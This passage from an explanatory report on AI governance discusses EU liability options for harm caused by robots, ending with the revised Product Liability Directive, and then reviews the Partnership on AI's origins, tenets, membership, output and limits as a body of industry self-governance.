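Under a fault rule, the resident has to show that somebody was careless and could have foreseen the harm. But the maker tested the robot properly, and the staff followed the manual. Delvaux worried about cases like this, where a court could accept both defences and leave the injured person to bear the whole loss.

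Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. Under the draft's version, the resident would need to prove only that she was injured and that the robot's behaviour caused the injury. But the law must still specify who pays, and the draft left room for argument about how the maker and the care home should divide the compensation. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive already imposed a form of strict liability, but it also required the victim to prove a defect. The maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, a defence well suited to cases where the robot learned the harmful behaviour afterwards.

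With compulsory insurance, the insurer pays the resident and can argue with the maker and the care home later. If the maker let its policy lapse, the fund pays. The cost could be modest. If 10,000 of these robots cause ten such injuries a year, claims come to €1 million, or €100 per robot before the insurers' own costs. Insurance doesn't decide who is liable, so it works best with strict liability. Otherwise the insurer can refuse to pay by arguing that its customer did nothing wrong.

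Under electronic personality, the resident claims against the robot, which has only the money people have set aside for it. If that fund holds €40,000, she is €60,000 short unless the law also lets her claim from the maker, the care home or an insurer. Those claims would get her the full amount even if the robot had no legal personality.

### The dispute over electronic personality

The best argument for electronic personality is that it would be convenient, whether or not robots have minds. Companies have no minds, and the law lets them own property, sign contracts and be sued for the same reason. A robot with the same status would give victims a single defendant, so they would not have to work out whether the maker, programmer, owner or trainer was responsible. It might also help with contracts. Delvaux noted that machines can choose a trading partner, negotiate terms and conclude a deal,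 which she thought the traditional rules could not handle.

The legal affairs committee had commissioned a study from the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans, who disagreed with the draft. In *European civil law rules in robotics* (2016), she called legal personality for robots unhelpful and inappropriate. She argued that a company can act in law only because people act through it, while a robot has no consciousness or will of its own. She also thought the status would blur the line between people and machines and could lead to claims that robots have rights, such as a right not to be destroyed.

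In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics made a similar case in an open letter to the European Commission. They wrote that the proposal rested on the false claim that nobody could prove liability for damage by self-learning robots, and on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. They also argued that robots would hold human rights under a natural person model, while a company model would still require humans to represent and direct them and a trust model would require a human trustee.

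Some of these objections are stronger than others. Delvaux never proposed human rights for robots, although her phrase "specific rights" invited the criticism, and Parliament removed the phrase. The comparison with companies is also less decisive than it looks, because a legislature could appoint a human administrator for each robot. But a human would then be in charge again, and it is unclear what the robot's personality would add. The letter was too confident about proof, since the Commission later accepted that victims can find it very hard to show how an AI system came to harm them. Delvaux replied that she wasn't sure personality was a good idea, but she was increasingly convinced that existing law was inadequate and wanted every option considered.

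The more serious problem is that people could use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in a 2017 paper. A maker that has paid a fixed sum into a robot's fund pays nothing more when the robot injures someone, so it has less reason to make the next model safer. Supporters can answer that contributions could rise after each accident, as insurance premiums do. That would help, but insurance can do the same without making the robot a legal person.

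### From the three reports to the law of 2026

In "Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'", Corinne Cath, Sandra Wachter and colleagues, then mostly at Oxford, compared the approaches of the White House, the Commons committee and the European Parliament. The paper first appeared as a working paper in December 2016, so they were judging Delvaux's draft before Parliament weakened it. They found that all three had dealt adequately with many ethical, social and economic questions, but that none had offered an overall political vision or a long-term strategy. They proposed an independent international council on AI and data ethics, and human dignity as the basis for policy. Their criticism is fair for the October report and the Commons report, but a little hard on Delvaux, who had set out to draft civil law.

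In a 2021 sequel, Huw Roberts and colleagues, including two of the original authors, compared only the EU and the United States. Both had published AI strategies by then, so the researchers could check what each had done to pursue its aims. They judged that both needed to improve, "especially the US".

By that time the EU had given up on electronic personality. In 2019 a group of experts advising the Commission concluded that such a status was unnecessary, because existing persons or bodies could answer for harm caused by AI. In October 2020 the Parliament took the same view. It asked instead for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million.

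The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, mainly aims to prevent harm. It bans some uses, sets requirements for high-risk systems and, unlike Delvaux's definition, covers AI without a body. Parts of it resemble her proposals. Providers must register many high-risk systems in an EU database, and an AI Office within the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Other parts resemble the White House's approach, since AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. The Act does not settle who compensates an injured person.

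In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for that. The directive would have kept the fault rule but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

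The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, remains in place. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Under the revised directive, software, including AI, counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

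The resident with the broken hip would have a much better case under these rules. She could argue that a robot that learns dangerous habits from hurried staff was badly designed from the start. If the maker still controlled the robot's software, for example by supplying updates, it could not avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale. The maker might still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless her country has abolished that defence.

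The directive requires no insurance and creates no general fund, so a victim could still go unpaid if the maker is insolvent. It covers only certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to property and loss of data. Someone unfairly refused a job or a loan by an AI system has to rely on other laws, and the withdrawn directive would have made some of those claims easier to prove.

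## The Partnership on AI: companies governing themselves

*Self-governance* means that companies set and apply rules for their own conduct without being legally required to. In September 2016, two weeks before the October report and the Commons report came out, five companies competing hard over AI set up a non-profit to work on such rules together. Its full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society.

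### How the rivals came together

Research scientists at Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had been talking for about a year, and early in 2016 they began to discuss a joint non-profit, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had proposed Stanford's hundred-year study, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, became interim co-chairs. The other founders were Yann LeCun of Facebook, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon and Greg Corrado of Google.

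In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016), Horvitz explained that a company with slightly better algorithms gets much more attention, which pushes everyone to work faster. Research on the social effects had not kept up. He and Ethan Fast, a Stanford student, had also analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles on AI and found that the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about jobs, ethics and loss of control had grown.

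The companies also wanted to reassure people. Herbrich said the Partnership would "improve customer trust", and Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought it was meant at least partly to defuse public fears. A body that exists partly to reassure the public has more reason to publish good principles than its members' failures.

On 28 September the founders announced that the Partnership would recommend best practices, help the public understand AI, and provide a forum for discussion. They promised to publish its research under an open licence, along with details of its meetings. The five companies would hold half of the ten board seats, and people from universities and non-profits would hold the rest. The companies pledged money for several years but did not disclose how much.

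They also said that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". Each company could still lobby for itself. Horvitz thought the Partnership's research might help regulators see where rules were needed.

### The eight tenets

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* lists eight principles that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". The table summarizes each principle and lists the conduct it would rule out if members took it literally.

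| Tenet | Conduct it would rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Benefit and empower as many people as possible | Nothing specific |
| 2. Educate the public, listen to it and address its questions | Refusing to answer public criticism |
| 3. Open research and dialogue on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications | Suppressing a study of AI's harms |
| 4. AI research needs to be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders | Unclear, since members endorse accountability without saying how it would work |
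| 5. Involve businesses that know particular fields | Nothing; it concerns whom the Partnership consults |
| 6. Protect privacy and security, make AI reliable, and oppose uses that violate human rights | Careless handling of data; unreliable systems; abusive uses |
| 7. People should be able to understand how AI systems operate | Perhaps selling systems that nobody can explain |
| 8. Cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists | Extreme secrecy, perhaps |

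The sixth tenet, the most substantive, commits members to opposing AI that "would violate international conventions or human rights", but members have disagreed about which systems do so. Amazon and Microsoft were well-known sellers of facial recognition, for example, while other members campaigned to ban it. Nobody is responsible under the tenets for settling such disputes.

The seventh tenet is weaker than it looks, because members state only that they believe understanding AI systems is important. A company can believe that while selling systems that nobody understands. A ban on systems that nobody could explain would have stopped much of the founders' own work in 2016. The third tenet is narrow, because it covers research on AI's implications and not on its design. In 2023 OpenAI, which had joined by then, could withhold the details of GPT-4 without breaking this tenet.

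The tenets do not provide for an inspector, a complaints procedure or penalties. The Verge (2018) reported that joining involved no legally binding promises. Members also did not commit to keeping the government informed of their progress, which the October report asked industry to do two weeks later.

Tenets, best practices and binding rules would apply differently to a member company that sells an app for making realistic videos of real people. The tenets commit it to respecting the interests of everyone affected. Under a more specific best practice, it should label the videos as AI-made in a way that viewers will notice. If it stops labelling them, other members can only object. Under a binding rule, such as the duty in the EU's AI Act to mark AI-made video, a regulator can investigate and fine the company. The Partnership wrote tenets and best practices, and left each company to apply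 them to itself.

### A wider membership

Apple joined the Partnership in January 2017, as Vanian (2017) reported in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*. The Partnership then filled the other half of its board with six independent trustees, who had the same voting power as the six from companies, according to the announcement in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). The independent trustees included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU); Deirdre Mulligan, whose study of privacy law the Stanford panel had relied on; and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit.

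Another trustee, Jason Furman, had been President Obama's chief economist and had signed the December report. In October 2017, the Partnership announced Terah Lyons as its first executive director. She had co-directed the White House initiative on the future of AI and helped lead its series of reports. Both knew the government's thinking well, though the Partnership had no official mandate.

The same announcement added 21 partners, including Amnesty International and Nvidia, to the existing 32. In April 2018, Terah Lyons told a congressional subcommittee that more than 120 people from these organisations were contributing to three working groups, one on labour, one on fairness and transparency, and one on safety-critical uses such as health care and transport (Lyons, 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). Each group had one chair from a company and one from a non-profit. She argued that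 letting a gulf open between AI's developers and the people it affects would limit progress and cause harm.

The Partnership also wanted members from outside the West, and in October 2018 it welcomed Baidu, the Chinese search company, as its first member from China (Partnership on AI, 2018). Baidu left in June 2020. Knight reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* that the company was said to have cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. Although the timing invites a political explanation, Baidu said that it still shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing a renewal.

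### What it produced

The Partnership took its firmest positions on criminal justice. It opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial, and in 2020 it published a paper on why the federal Bureau of Prisons should not use PATTERN, a risk score it considered racially biased. The Bureau was using the score to help decide which prisoners to release early during the pandemic.

In the same year, the Partnership launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that now holds more than 1,000 reports. It resembles the accident records that aviation engineers learn from, except that reporting to it is voluntary, whereas airlines are legally required to report accidents.

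The Partnership's work on synthetic media, meaning pictures, sound and video that AI has made or altered, began in 2019 with a contest to detect deepfakes. *Progress Through Partnership*, its timeline of its first ten years, credits conversations among members with inspiring the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains a technical standard for attaching a record of origin and editing to a file. In 2023 the Partnership published a framework of good practice for companies that build tools for synthetic media and for those that create or share it. Ten organisations supported the framework at the start.

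In 2023 the Partnership also published guidance on releasing foundation models. It recommends different precautions depending on how capable a model is and how its developer releases it. More recently the Partnership has written about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Whether members changed their conduct

The clearest example is the Partnership's 2021 recommendations on how to treat the people AI companies pay to label training data. According to the Partnership's timeline, DeepMind adopted the recommendations a year later. Meta cited the Partnership's norms on publishing research when it released its language model OPT-175B in 2022, but citing norms is weaker evidence of influence than changing a plan because of them.

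The synthetic media framework goes a little further by requiring each supporter to write a case study of how it applied the framework. Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists sixteen, from organisations including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and the BBC, and the number reached eighteen in 2025. This requirement is the closest thing the Partnership has to enforcement, but the supporters describe their own conduct, and a case study can't show what a company would have done without the framework.

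Some members saw no change at all. The digital rights group Access Now joined in 2019 and warned at the time that ethical principles had to come with binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020. In its letter, Access Now gave several reasons:

- Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership.
- It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes, or led them to consult civil society systematically.
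- Members' views differed so much that the resulting publications were of little use to it.
- It wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and the Partnership would not support them.

Lyons replied in an interview with VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. She pointed to Facebook's and Microsoft's part in the deepfake contest and said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said that the Partnership chose case by case where it could have the most impact.

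Access Now's last reason was partly a disagreement about aims, since a body that seeks consensus among sellers and opponents of facial recognition was unlikely to call for a ban. The group's complaint about company attitudes is more damaging, and Lyons's reply did little to answer it, because joining a contest to detect deepfakes requires little of a company and may help its business. In June 2020 Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police, but they did so during nationwide protests over racial justice, and the Partnership had no position on the matter.

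### When self-governance works

The Partnership's supporters can point to its technical knowledge and the range of its members. The ACLU could discuss facial recognition with the companies that sold it, and the people writing guidance could ask those who built the systems whether it would work. A voluntary body can also act before a legislature does. The Partnership published its synthetic media framework in 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. But publishing guidance is faster than getting companies to follow it, as Lyons's reply suggests.

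How well companies govern themselves depends on what each would gain by ignoring a rule. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two rival companies can each adopt a common format for labelling AI-made pictures. Adopting it costs each company $1 million and brings in $3 million of extra business if the other adopts it too, but nothing if the other doesn't. Once both have agreed, a company that dropped out would save $1 million but lose $3 million, so all they need is a forum where they can agree.

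Now suppose the rule is to delay a risky product by six months, and a company gains $50 million by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Each company then does better by breaking the agreement, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. Discussion may build some trust, but only a penalty of more than $50 million would make the promise reliable. The Partnership has done best on problems of the first kind, such as technical standards. Safety rules that reduce a company's sales are often of the second kind, which is the main argument for law.

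Critics also doubt the Partnership's independence because companies fund it. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, its main company donations are for general use rather than chosen projects, and board members don't decide what a project finds. These are sensible protections against direct interference, but staff may still avoid subjects that would drive a large donor away. The Partnership opposed a risk score that a government agency used, but took no position on facial recognition, which its own members sold. By October 2020 it had also produced no research on how AI concentrates power in large technology companies. This doesn't prove that donors influenced the Partnership, but it is what one would expect if they had. Such influence is hard to check because the Partnership rarely discloses which members contributed to a policy paper.

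The charge that companies use the Partnership as a substitute for law is harder to prove. The Partnership's work on the EU code helped put a law into practice, and American agencies have cited its guidance. A company can still point to its membership when it argues against regulation, whatever the Partnership intends.

### The tenth year and the Frontier Model Forum

By July 2026 the Partnership had more than 150 partners, up from 128 in 2024, but it remains small. Its revenue was $9.0 million in 2024, up from $6.5 million in 2023, according to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). In 2023 it spent $1.5 million more than it received. Companies supplied 80 percent of the 2024 revenue. In 2025 their share fell to 53 percent and philanthropy supplied the rest, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

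The partners listed in that report include OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and IBM, but not Anthropic or xAI. Baidu has not returned. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members in 2020, are no longer listed, though the ACLU is.

In July 2026 the Partnership announced a public "Progress Hub", where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI responsible, and an annual report on whether those efforts work. The hub is due to open in spring 2027. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, said in the announcement that the field "does not lack principles" but does lack proof. Access Now said something similar in 2020. Organisations will still volunteer their own information, so much depends on how thoroughly the annual report checks it.

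Companies that build the most capable models now have a separate body for safety. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic formed the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, described its role as "coordinating best practices and sharing research on frontier AI safety" (quoted in Lucariello, 2023). The Forum deals only with the most advanced general-purpose models, and its members are all companies that develop them, whereas the Partnership deals with AI of all kinds, including its effects on workers and the news, and gives non-profits half of its board seats.

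The Forum is smaller and more technical than the Partnership, so its members can discuss dangerous capabilities or security flaws that companies would not want to describe to 150 organisations. But they hear less from outside critics, and the Forum is just as voluntary. Anthropic helped to found the Forum but is not a partner in the Partnership, although Amodei was one of the Partnership's first independent trustees.
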